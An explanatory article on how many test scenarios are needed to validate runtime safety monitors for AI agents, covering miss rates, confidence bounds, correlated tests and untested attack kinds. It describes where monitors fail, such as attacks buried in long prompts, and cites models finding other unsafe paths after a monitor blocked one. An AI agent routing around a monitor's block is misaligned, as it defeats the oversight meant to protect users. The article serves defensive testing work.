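# How many test scenarios are needed to validate a runtime safety monitor?

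## What a runtime safety monitor does and what validating it means

A runtime safety monitor inspects what an AI system reads, reasons or does while people are using it, and flags or blocks whatever it classifies as dangerous. The number of test scenarios needed to validate a monitor depends on what the tester wants to claim about it. Twenty scenarios can show that a monitor caught those particular attacks, but even if it caught all twenty, they are too few to show that it misses fewer than one attack in ten. The type of scenario matters too, since a hundred thousand scenarios from coding work would still be poor evidence about a monitor for a household robot.

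*AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an ISO standard's definition of validation, which is confirmation, through objective evidence, that something meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Under that definition, a monitor can be valid only for a stated use. NIST also rejects any one-size-fits-all formula in its later guidance on the statistics of AI testing, which *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) summarises.

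Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That advice is for the early development of an agent, when each change tends to have an effect large enough for a small suite to detect. Anthropic does not offer it as a standard for validating a safety component.

### What a monitor inspects and when it acts

Runtime safety monitoring is older than language models. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces it to dependability engineering, where a safety monitor observes a system's inputs, states and outputs and triggers a protective response when a safety property fails. Much of the current work concerns agents, which are language models that call software tools and can therefore send email, move money or delete files. A monitor can observe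 an agent at several points.

A monitor can check the user's prompt alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind, built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A monitor can also check the traffic between an agent and its tools. Microsoft Foundry, for example, applies guardrails both when the agent calls a tool and when the tool responds, according to *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions runtime controls check. Other monitors follow the whole trajectory, which is the sequence of actions and results so far, or use the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text.

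A monitor in one of these positions can miss a danger that is obvious from another. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a widely known text classifier, judging a command that deletes everything on a Unix machine. Its verdict depends on the surrounding text and ignores the fact that the deletion is irreversible. A monitor that checks tool calls one at a time can miss a violation that spans several calls. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes a payments assistant that must not send any one recipient more than a fixed sum per day. Each transfer can look fine by itself, so only a monitor that keeps a running total will catch the breach. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most existing systems verify single actions and that none reliably extends this to the safety of a whole task at scale.

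Many agent monitors are gates, which receive a proposed action before it takes effect and allow it, block it or substitute another. If the action is irreversible, this is the only time a monitor can usefully intervene, but gates have limits that testing cannot remove. Ray proves that a gate cannot enforce a rule such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The payment does not break the rule when it is proposed, and the gate cannot reverse it later if no confirmation follows.

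Other monitors act during a task or inspect the result when the agent finishes. Some try to predict violations. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A simple rule fires late, when the ten minutes are up. ProbGuard uses recorded executions to estimate how often the agent moves between each pair of states, then computes the probability that the current execution will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In driving tests, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a setting that raised no false alarms. Tests of a predictive monitor therefore have to score when the alarm came as well as whether it came.

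### The main types

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules. In AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In their worked example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule is triggered before any transfer and checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, the user must confirm the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, run some other action, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

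Anyone can read such a rule and see what it covers, but somebody must have thought of the hazard, and a computer must be able to evaluate the condition. Dario and colleagues point out that this works well when engineers can measure the state of the system and write the hazard down, but badly for a neural network that detects runways in camera images, because nobody can state the safety property in terms of pixels or neuron values. Office software can have the same problem. Enforcing the rule "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" requires judging whether a message contains personal data, so the rule depends on a classifier that can make mistakes.

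Trained classifiers learn the judgement from labelled examples. Llama Guard, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to sort inputs and outputs into hazard categories. A prompted language model needs no such training. The operator gives a general-purpose model written instructions and the case to judge, and the model returns a verdict. Using a model as capable as the monitored one to check every interaction could double the operator's bill.

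A probe is much cheaper because it is a small classifier that takes as input activations the monitored model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes came close to the accuracy of prompted Gemini models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. They also built cascades, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. A cascade that passed on about 8% of cases made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

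A reviewer can find some of the gaps in a fixed rule just by reading it. But a learned monitor has to be judged almost entirely by its verdicts on test cases, and the tester has to make sure that it wasn't trained on those cases.

### Scenarios, runs and the two ways of being wrong

A scenario is one test situation with a known right answer, either that the monitor should act or that it should let the situation pass. A run is one execution of a scenario, and the scenario suite is the full set of scenarios. Anthropic uses task, trial and evaluation suite for nearly the same things, and recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies between trials. To test whether the right answer is known, it asks whether two experts working independently would reach the same verdict.

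A suite needs both kinds of scenario, since a monitor can fail in both directions. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that it lets through. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags or blocks. In Ray's notation these are conditional probabilities,

miss rate = P(monitor lets the case pass | the case is dangerous)

false alarm rate = P(monitor acts | the case is harmless)

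and the condition after the bar fixes which scenarios belong in the denominator. Take an invented suite of 100 scenarios:

| | Monitor acts | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous scenarios | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Harmless scenarios | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The miss rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. The false alarm rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Accuracy is high despite the missed dangerous cases because 80 of the 100 cases were safe, so even a monitor that never acted would score 80%.

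Suppose the tester adds 900 more harmless scenarios and the false alarm rate stays at 5%. The real monitor's accuracy rises to 94.5%, but the monitor that never acts now scores higher, at 98%. The miss rate is unchanged because it still depends on the same 20 dangerous scenarios, each of which moves it by five percentage points. Someone who reads "tested on 1,000 scenarios" will probably not guess that only 20 of them test whether the monitor misses dangers.

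Published results show the same effect. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested had a combined error of 3.53% but missed 87.88% of the attacks planted in very long prompts. The combined figure is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses. This weighting is sensible because attacks are rare in real traffic and an oversensitive monitor would mostly bother innocent users, but it makes the combined figure nearly useless for judging misses. A monitor can also miss many dangerous cases despite high precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct. When Wang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write AgentSpec rules for household robots, the rules reached a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Recall is the share of dangerous cases caught, so the rules missed about 29% of them.

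A low miss rate on its own proves just as little. Most learned monitors produce a score and act when it exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms, and a monitor that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Another probe in the Gemini study missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts. A tester should therefore report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and fix that threshold before looking at the test results.

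### Four claims that a test might support

Suppose a monitor has done well on its suite, on both rates. What may its developer now say?

The most modest claim is that the monitor worked on the cases tested. The evidence is the test record, plus repeated runs if the monitor or the agent varies from run to run. The claim is useful even though it covers only those cases. For example, if the cases are past failures, the developer learns that they no longer get past the monitor.

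People usually want to claim that the monitor works on cases from the same source, including untested ones. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar items. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because the tester could have picked other items. Two language models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy yet show no clear difference in generalised accuracy.

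To support the wider claim, the scenarios have to be roughly a fair sample from a source that the tester can describe. They also have to be held out, meaning they weren't used to build the monitor, tune it or choose it over its rivals. Scenarios that a developer invented meet the first condition poorly, because they sample only what the developer could imagine, and an attacker may think of different ones.

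Testing more scenarios from one source strengthens the claim about that source but does very little to show that the monitor works in new domains, where a domain is a kind of task, environment or data source. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) states that there is no guarantee that a monitoring approach will perform similarly with a different model or in a different application. Even a small shift can change performance. The probe that missed 87.88% of attacks in long prompts missed only 9.98% in short ones. Both sets of prompts concerned cyberattacks, but in the long ones the harmful request sat among whole repositories of code. A probe that averages over every position in the text can lose a signal that occupies a tiny part of it. A thousand more short prompts would have measured the 9.98% miss rate more precisely, but only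 tests in the new conditions could have revealed the higher rate.

Then there is the claim that matters most to whoever has to live with the system, that the monitor reduces harm in live use. Here the thing under test is the system with its monitor, compared with the same system without it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes the basic method as playing the same scenarios twice, once with the monitor and once without, and counting the critical misbehaviour avoided and the interventions that were unnecessary. Guerin and colleagues define three quantities for the comparison, each an average over the situations the system will meet, weighted by how likely they are:

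- Safety Gain is the safety score of the monitored system minus that of the unmonitored one.
- Residual Hazard is the safety score of an ideal, error-free system minus that of the monitored one.
- Availability Cost is the amount of useful work that the system loses because of the monitor.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system, so reporting the gain alone doesn't show how much danger remains. Some errors are harmless in context. For example, a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive exactly as before. A monitor that catches many harmless errors but few serious ones will therefore have a low miss rate but a small Safety Gain.

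A more basic problem with scores on recorded cases is that a block changes what the agent does next. The agent may give up, ask the user, or try something else, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites measurements in which models found other unsafe paths after a monitor blocked the direct one. Ray shows formally that once blocking affects what the agent later proposes, scores on fixed cases and recordings of the unmonitored agent may not be enough to determine how safe and useful the monitored system will be. Validation therefore requires running the monitor and agent together. When Wang, Wei and colleagues did this with ProbGuard on household tasks, the version that re-prompted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline task completion. A version that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but completed fewer tasks. Unlike a miss rate, these figures describe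 the whole system, but they come from benchmark tasks. How far they would hold in real kitchens depends on how well the benchmark matches the operational distribution, the mix of situations the robot would meet there.

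## How many independent scenarios a claimed miss rate requires

A developer who wants to claim a miss rate for untested cases can calculate in advance how many scenarios the claim needs. The calculation assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of their source and that they are independent, meaning that for a given miss rate, the monitor's verdict on one scenario doesn't help predict its verdict on another. Ten rewordings of one attack aren't independent, and the next section shows how much that matters. All counts below are of dangerous scenarios. The same arithmetic gives the number of harmless scenarios needed to claim a false alarm rate.

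### When the monitor misses nothing

Call the true miss rate p. The monitor catches any one dangerous scenario with probability 1 − p, and because the scenarios are independent, these probabilities multiply. Its chance of catching all n of them is

(1 − p)^n

A monitor that misses one attack in ten therefore has a 0.9^20, or 12%, chance of a perfect score on twenty scenarios. That is too high for a perfect score to rule out a 10% miss rate. To rule it out at 95% confidence, the tester needs a suite long enough that such luck would happen at most 5% of the time:

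(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 10% this gives −2.996 / −0.1054 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29.

A monitor with a miss rate of 10% or more would catch all 29 attacks less than 5% of the time. If the monitor catches all 29, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 10%. The 95% means that, over many repeated tests, this method would set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this monitor's miss rate is below 10%. To calculate that probability, the tester also needs an assumption about how likely different miss rates were before the test, as in the Bayesian methods below.

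The table gives the number of dangerous scenarios needed for an upper bound at 95% confidence.

| Claimed miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

For the column with no misses, n is about 3/p when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. If a monitor catches all n scenarios, the upper bound on its miss rate is therefore about 3/n, so 100 clean scenarios support a claim of about 3%. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same rule for fatal accidents in automated driving, with 9.2 in place of 3 at 99.99% confidence.

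### What each miss costs

A monitor can get through n scenarios with at most one miss in two ways. It can miss none, or it can miss exactly one, which could be any of the n. The chance of one or the other is

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

Setting this to 0.05 gives the 46, 93 and 473 in the table, so allowing one miss requires nearly 60% more scenarios. Adding similar terms covers two or more misses. The value of p that makes the sum exactly 0.05 is the exact binomial upper bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound. For the 6 misses in 20 and the 4 false alarms in 80 of the previous section's invented suite, the upper bounds are about 51% and 11%.

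The tester has to choose the number of permitted misses before starting. Suppose the plan was 299 scenarios with no misses allowed, but the monitor misses one and the tester extends the test to 473. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% can now pass with either no misses in 299 scenarios or one in 473, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Good monitors that fail

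Many monitors that meet the claimed limit will still fail the zero-miss test. For example, a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit of 1%, has a probability of 0.995^299, or about 22%, of getting through 299 scenarios without a miss. It would fail the test nearly four times out of five.

A test's power is the chance that it passes a monitor that deserves to pass. For the 299-scenario test to have 80% power, the monitor's true miss rate would need to be about 0.075%, or one attack in 1,340, which is about a thirteenth of the claimed rate.

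A longer suite that allows some misses is less likely to reject a monitor that meets the claimed rate. With 473 scenarios and one permitted miss, a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes 32% of the time. With about 1,940 scenarios and twelve permitted misses, it passes about 82% of the time, while a monitor with a true rate of 1% still passes only 5% of the time. A developer who expects a miss rate of 0.5% and wants to claim 1% should therefore plan for nearly two thousand dangerous scenarios, since the 299 in the table is only the minimum.

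### Starting again after a repair

Twelve misses in 1,940 scenarios are statistically acceptable, but each is a known failure of the monitor, and few developers would leave it unfixed. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility company wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. Its simulator could generate demands with the same statistics as real operation. The zero-failure rule requires 4,603 demands to meet this target. If the software failed once and testing simply continued, the total would rise to 6,636.

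The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, however good its overall record. After a failure, the developers would have to repair the software, and the regulator would count only the failure-free demands since the repair, because a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. Similarly, retraining a learned monitor on a missed attack can make it miss attacks it used to catch.

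The repaired system has to start again, and Littlewood and Wright show that repeating a test of the original length can be too lenient, even with no credit for earlier successes. An early failure is evidence that the developers did poor work or that the problem is hard, and repeating the original length doesn't account for that evidence. By their calculation, software that fails on demand 1,000 should, once repaired, handle 5,635 further demands without failing. If it fails on the very first demand, the requirement rises to 6,634. Retesting until the monitor passes can also let a bad monitor through. A monitor with a 1% miss rate that took a fresh 299-scenario test fourteen times, with no improvement in between, would more likely than not pass at least once.

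The same calculation requires less further testing when the failure comes late. After a failure on demand 4,602, the last in Littlewood and Wright's version of the test, it requires only 2,033 more demands. They therefore prefer to state the requirement as the chance of trouble-free operation over some number of future demands. Under that rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the original test. They concede that even this rule doesn't allow for a repair that makes the software much worse.

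Suppose a monitor with a claimed limit of 1% at 95% confidence misses the 50th of 299 planned scenarios. By plain subtraction, the repaired version should be tested on at least 473 − 50 = 423 new scenarios. If the miss comes late enough in the test, the subtraction gives fewer than 299, but a cautious tester would still run the full 299. The scenarios have to be new because the developer has already used the old ones to make the repair.

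### Error bars on small suites

Many evaluations of language models report a measured rate with an error bar from the normal approximation, which treats the measured rate as if it came from a bell curve around the true one. For a measured rate r on n items, the 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

When the monitor misses nothing, r is zero and the interval has zero width, so just twenty scenarios without a miss would appear to establish a miss rate of exactly 0%, which they can't do.

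Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals are wrong. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the bell-curve approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 test results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. Even at 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Their advice concerns suites of fewer than a few hundred items, but they deliberately name no exact size at which the approximation becomes safe.

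The shortfall can be much larger than 2.5 points for a good monitor. Those simulations spread the true rates evenly, but a good monitor's miss rate is close to zero, where the approximation is least accurate. With a true miss rate of 1% and 100 scenarios, the monitor has a 37% chance of missing nothing, which produces the zero-width interval. So the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

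Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. The Wilson interval still uses a bell curve but calculates the curve's width from each candidate true rate, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when no misses are observed. They consider the exact binomial interval too wide, though it contains the true rate at least as often as promised. The difference is small for twenty scenarios with no misses, where the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 16.1% with either recommended method and 16.8% with the exact one.

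The Wilson bound makes sense for comparing models on a benchmark, but the exact bound is better for a safety claim because the Wilson bound can be too optimistic when the miss rate is near zero. After twenty scenarios with no misses, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is 11.9%. Yet a monitor that misses 12% of attacks would catch all twenty 7.8% of the time, more than the 5% the tester meant to allow.

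### What prior evidence can save

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible miss rates before the test. It then gives more weight to the rates that explain the results well. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every miss rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After x misses in n scenarios, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), a standard curve on the interval from 0 to 1. If x is zero, the probability that the miss rate is below some limit L is

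1 − (1 − L)^(n + 1)

This method requires 298 scenarios, while the confidence bound requires 299. Littlewood and Wright prove that the two methods always differ by exactly one. Unlike the confidence bound, this method lets the tester say that there is a 95% probability that this monitor's miss rate is below 1%, if the uniform prior was reasonable.

Under the Bayesian version, a monitor that has gone n scenarios without a miss has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of catching all of the next m attacks. Passing the 299-scenario test supports a claimed miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but the chance of catching all of the next 100 attacks is 300/400, or 75%. An operator who expects 100 attacks should therefore plan for a one-in-four chance that at least one gets through.

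A uniform prior is pessimistic about a carefully built monitor, because it gives only a 1% chance, before testing, that the miss rate is below 1%. A tester with relevant earlier evidence could use a prior that favours low rates. The prior Beta(1, 100), for instance, has the same effect as 99 clean scenarios already completed, so 199 more would be enough. But a prior specifies a probability for every possible miss rate, and hardly anyone can justify all of them. Two reasonable people may choose different priors from the same evidence and disagree about whether the monitor has passed.

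Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, asks the tester for much less. The tester states a single belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%", and the method then uses whichever prior fits that belief and is least favourable to the claim. Suppose the belief is that the miss rate is at most e with probability c, and the claim is that it is below a higher limit L. The least favourable prior puts all of c exactly at e, the worst rate that the belief allows, and puts the rest at L, where a bad monitor has the best chance of a lucky clean score. After n clean scenarios, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

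c(1 − e)^n / [c(1 − e)^n + (1 − c)(1 − L)^n]

With e = 0.1% and L = 1%, a tester who starts 90% confident needs 83 clean scenarios to reach 95%. One who starts at 80% needs 173, and one who starts at 50% needs 326. The last figure is more than the zero-miss rule requires, so prior evidence this weak doesn't reduce the number of scenarios needed.

The saving is justified only if the 90% is based on evidence other than the test itself, such as an earlier version's record on a different suite or a proof that a fixed rule covers every case of a certain kind. That evidence must also apply to the monitor under test and the same sort of attacks, so a developer's general confidence in the team isn't enough.

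A single miss can remove the entire advantage. The stated belief allows for all good monitors having a miss rate of exactly zero. If they do, one miss proves that this monitor isn't good, and the guaranteed probability falls to zero. The tester then has to state a further belief, such as how likely very small but non-zero miss rates are, or use the ordinary binomial bound.

### Very low miss rates

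Cutting the claimed miss rate tenfold requires about ten times as many scenarios. A monitor would have to catch every one of about three million independent attacks to support a claim that it misses fewer than one in a million.

This problem arose in aviation long before language models. Some aircraft systems must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per flight, and Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to measure that in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a ten-hour flight, the requirement means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy of the system would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a decent estimate.

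Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could extrapolate from how a program improves as they remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy might reduce the number of scenarios needed. If two monitors watch the same agent and either can block it, an attack succeeds only when both miss it. If their misses are independent and each monitor misses about 3.2% of attacks, together they would miss 0.1%. By the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues, about 117 clean scenarios for each monitor would then be enough for a claim that takes 2,995 when the pair is tested as a unit.

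But independence needs its own evidence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks also tend to fail together. Even when Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers with separate data and different architectures, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. If the misses of two monitors with 3.2% miss rates were that closely correlated, about 1.9% of attacks would get past both, nineteen times the claimed figure. Proving that the correlation is small enough would require counting joint misses, which takes as many scenarios as testing the pair directly.

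A monitor is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect. Much of the million years of testing arises because a flight control program handles ten or more inputs every second and a test takes as long as real operation. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time would shrink to 1.32 years if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because such systems are not usually real-time, but many monitors resemble it, since attacks may be rare and a tester can replay recorded ones quickly.

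The supply of independent attacks with trustworthy labels then runs short. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point about conventional software. They write that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the more important doubts now are whether the test equipment works and whether it judges each result correctly. In a suite of three million attacks, one wrong label in every 10,000 would mean 300 wrong labels, while the claim depends on there being no misses.

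Butler and Finelli see two options and like neither. Society can relax the requirement to a level that tests can measure, or give up on measuring and rely on other arguments, such as a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about testing. In their 2011 paper they stand by it, but they object to readers who attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, on what evidence its developers can collect and on how much testing they can do.

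They propose combining different kinds of evidence and stating openly how much confidence the combination supports. They also want developers to choose designs that are easier to test and prove, and the industry to record which methods have worked. They complain that nobody had kept such records, not even of how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without them, it is hard to justify the 90% starting confidence that would cut a monitor's test from 299 scenarios to 83.

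If the combined evidence still falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini think society should either not deploy the system or accept a weaker requirement, at least early in the system's life. They regard this choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

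## Why the number of test runs overstates the evidence

The zero-miss formula assumes that each run is an independent scenario, drawn fairly from the situations the claim covers. A developer who reports 1,000 runs has rarely tested 1,000 such scenarios. The runs may repeat a few dozen situations, in proportions that differ from real use. The test suite may omit some kinds of attack, and the developer may have tuned the monitor to the suite. In all these cases, the true miss rate can be well above the calculated bound, and more runs of the same kind won't help much.

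### Repeated runs of one scenario

Suppose a tester runs 40 dangerous scenarios 25 times each, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If the monitor catches an attack on the first run, it will probably catch it on the other 24, so those runs add little information. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the runs actually made:

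effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is the correlation between the verdicts on two runs of the same scenario. If r is 0, every run counts in full. If r is 1, all runs of a scenario give the same verdict and the scenario counts once. For r = 0.8,

1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.8) = 1,000 / 20.2 = 49.5

so the 1,000 runs are worth about 50 independent ones.

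The formula comes from splitting the variation in verdicts into two parts. Some scenarios are harder than others, and the same scenario can also turn out differently on different runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average over k scenarios, each run m times, as

(variance between scenarios) / k + (variance between runs) / (k × m)

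Running each scenario more times reduces only the part of the estimate's variance that comes from variation within scenarios. The correlation r is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios, and substituting it into the variance of the estimate gives the formula for effective sample size. With r = 0.8, running each of the 40 scenarios five times raises the effective sample size from 40 to 48. More runs of the same scenarios cannot raise it above 40/0.8 = 50.

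Mustahsan and colleagues measured this correlation for AI agents with web search on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. They ran each question 64 times and found values from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. At those correlations, the 1,000 runs would provide as much evidence as 51 to 121 independent runs. A monitor may be more consistent than those agents, which were answering questions. A fixed rule applied to a recorded action gives the same verdict every time, so its 1,000 runs provide exactly as much evidence as 40.

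Ignoring the correlation between repeated runs of the same item makes error bars too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites Miller's finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for this correlation. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a standard error that is three times too small is equivalent to overstating the sample size ninefold.

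If the monitor misses nothing, the tester can't estimate r, because every verdict is the same. The safe course is to count each scenario once. A monitor can't be more likely to catch an attack 25 times in a row than to catch it once, so this count is valid whatever the value of r. Forty scenarios with no misses in 25 runs each give an upper bound of 7.2% on the miss rate at 95% confidence. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would give 0.3%.

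Repeated runs help measure how reliably the monitor stops one particular attack. An attack that gets through on 4% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent tries. But new scenarios improve an estimate of the miss rate across attacks more than repeated runs do. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when most of the variation lies between items. Running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten items forty times each.

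### Scenarios from one template or one author

New scenarios can also be near-copies of each other. A tester might write 15 attack templates and fill in different names, files and amounts to make 20 scenarios from each. The same formula applies, with m now the number of scenarios per template and r the correlation between verdicts on two scenarios from the same template. If r is 0.5, the 300 scenarios provide as much evidence as 300 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 29, independent scenarios. A clean result on 300 independent scenarios would support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, but a clean result on these 300 would support only a claim that it is below 10%.

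Scenarios by the same author tend to have weaker correlations, but the groups are larger. If three people write 100 scenarios each and r is 0.1, the 300 scenarios provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. An author who never thinks of hiding an instruction in a calendar invitation will leave that attack out of all 100. If one person writes the whole suite, the correlation can't be estimated from it, because there is no other author's work to compare it with.

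Testers of conventional software have long known that similar inputs tend to fail together. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that the inputs that make a program fail often cluster in a "failure region", and a program that starts receiving inputs from that region may fail repeatedly. Similarly, if a scenario template falls wholly outside the monitor's failure regions, every scenario generated from it will be clean, however many there are. A cautious tester who sees no misses can therefore count each template as one test, as with repeated runs. Fifteen clean templates give an upper bound of 18% on the miss rate, provided the templates are a fair sample.

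### When the test mix differs from real use

Suppose half the dangerous scenarios in a suite are of an easy type, of which the monitor misses 2%, and half are of a hard type, of which it misses 30%. The measured miss rate is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

If 90% of real attacks are hard, the miss rate in use is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2%

A suite ten times larger with the same even split would only narrow the error bars around 16%. A tester who knows how common each type is in real use can instead measure each type separately and weight the results accordingly. But before deployment those frequencies are often guesses, and they can change afterwards because attackers who discover that the hard type gets through will use it more.

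*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) calculates how high the failure rate could be when the mix of scenarios in testing differs from the mix in operation. The paper is about systems that shut down nuclear reactors in response to several classes of plant incident. For a monitor, the classes would be kinds of attack.

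Suppose the monitor has missed nothing. Class i has had n_i tests, makes up a share s_i of real attacks and has an unknown miss rate p_i. Bishop and Povyakalo treat a set of miss rates as still possible if it would produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. They use an approximation that errs on the safe side, under which the possible sets are those where

p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + … ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3

The left-hand side is the number of misses that the tests should have produced on average. The miss rate in real use is s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …, and the worst case puts all the misses in the class that has the fewest tests relative to its real share. Provided that class has had at least three tests,

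upper bound ≈ 3 × (the largest s_i / n_i)

When the test mix matches real use, s_i / n_i is the same for every class and the bound is the usual 3/n.

The paper's numerical example has 3,000 clean tests in five classes, one with only 6 tests. It assumes that any one class might be ten percentage points more common in real use than in the tests.

| Tests | Real mix | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
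|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Same as the test mix | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | Any one class up to ten points more common | 4.0% |
| 3,300, with 300 extra in the rarest class | Any one class up to ten points more common | 0.22% |
| 4,500, with 300 extra in every class | Any one class up to ten points more common | 0.10% |

A modest error in the assumed mix of scenarios raises the bound fortyfold, and 300 well-placed tests reverse most of that increase. Spreading those tests in proportion to the original mix would have put fewer than one in the rarest class.

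The method also works when a developer knows only that no kind of attack will exceed some share of real attacks. Suppose there are ten kinds, any of which might make up half of real attacks, and the developer wants to claim a miss rate below 1%. Each kind then needs about 3 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 150 scenarios with no misses, or 1,500 altogether. If attackers might switch entirely to whichever kind works best, each kind needs about 300, or 3,000 altogether. The 299 scenarios of the zero-miss rule are enough only if their mix of attacks matches the real one.

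### Kinds of danger that nobody tested

A kind of attack missing from the suite has no tests at all, so even a 100% miss rate there is compatible with a clean record. Suppose such kinds make up a share u of real attacks, and b is the upper bound on the miss rate for the kinds that were in the suite. The miss rate in real use can then be as high as

(1 − u) × b + u

This formula follows from Bishop and Povyakalo's method of looking for the worst miss rates the tests allow, though they don't give it themselves. With b = 1% and u = 10%, the result is 0.9% + 10% = 10.9%. If the tester ran a million more scenarios of the old kinds without a miss, b would fall almost to zero, but the total would still be 10%. To claim an overall miss rate below 1% in this way, the developer would have to show that u is below 1%.

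This is a worst case, and a good monitor may well catch new kinds of attack. But a developer needs separate evidence to claim that it does, such as a test on kinds of attack deliberately left out of the monitor's development.

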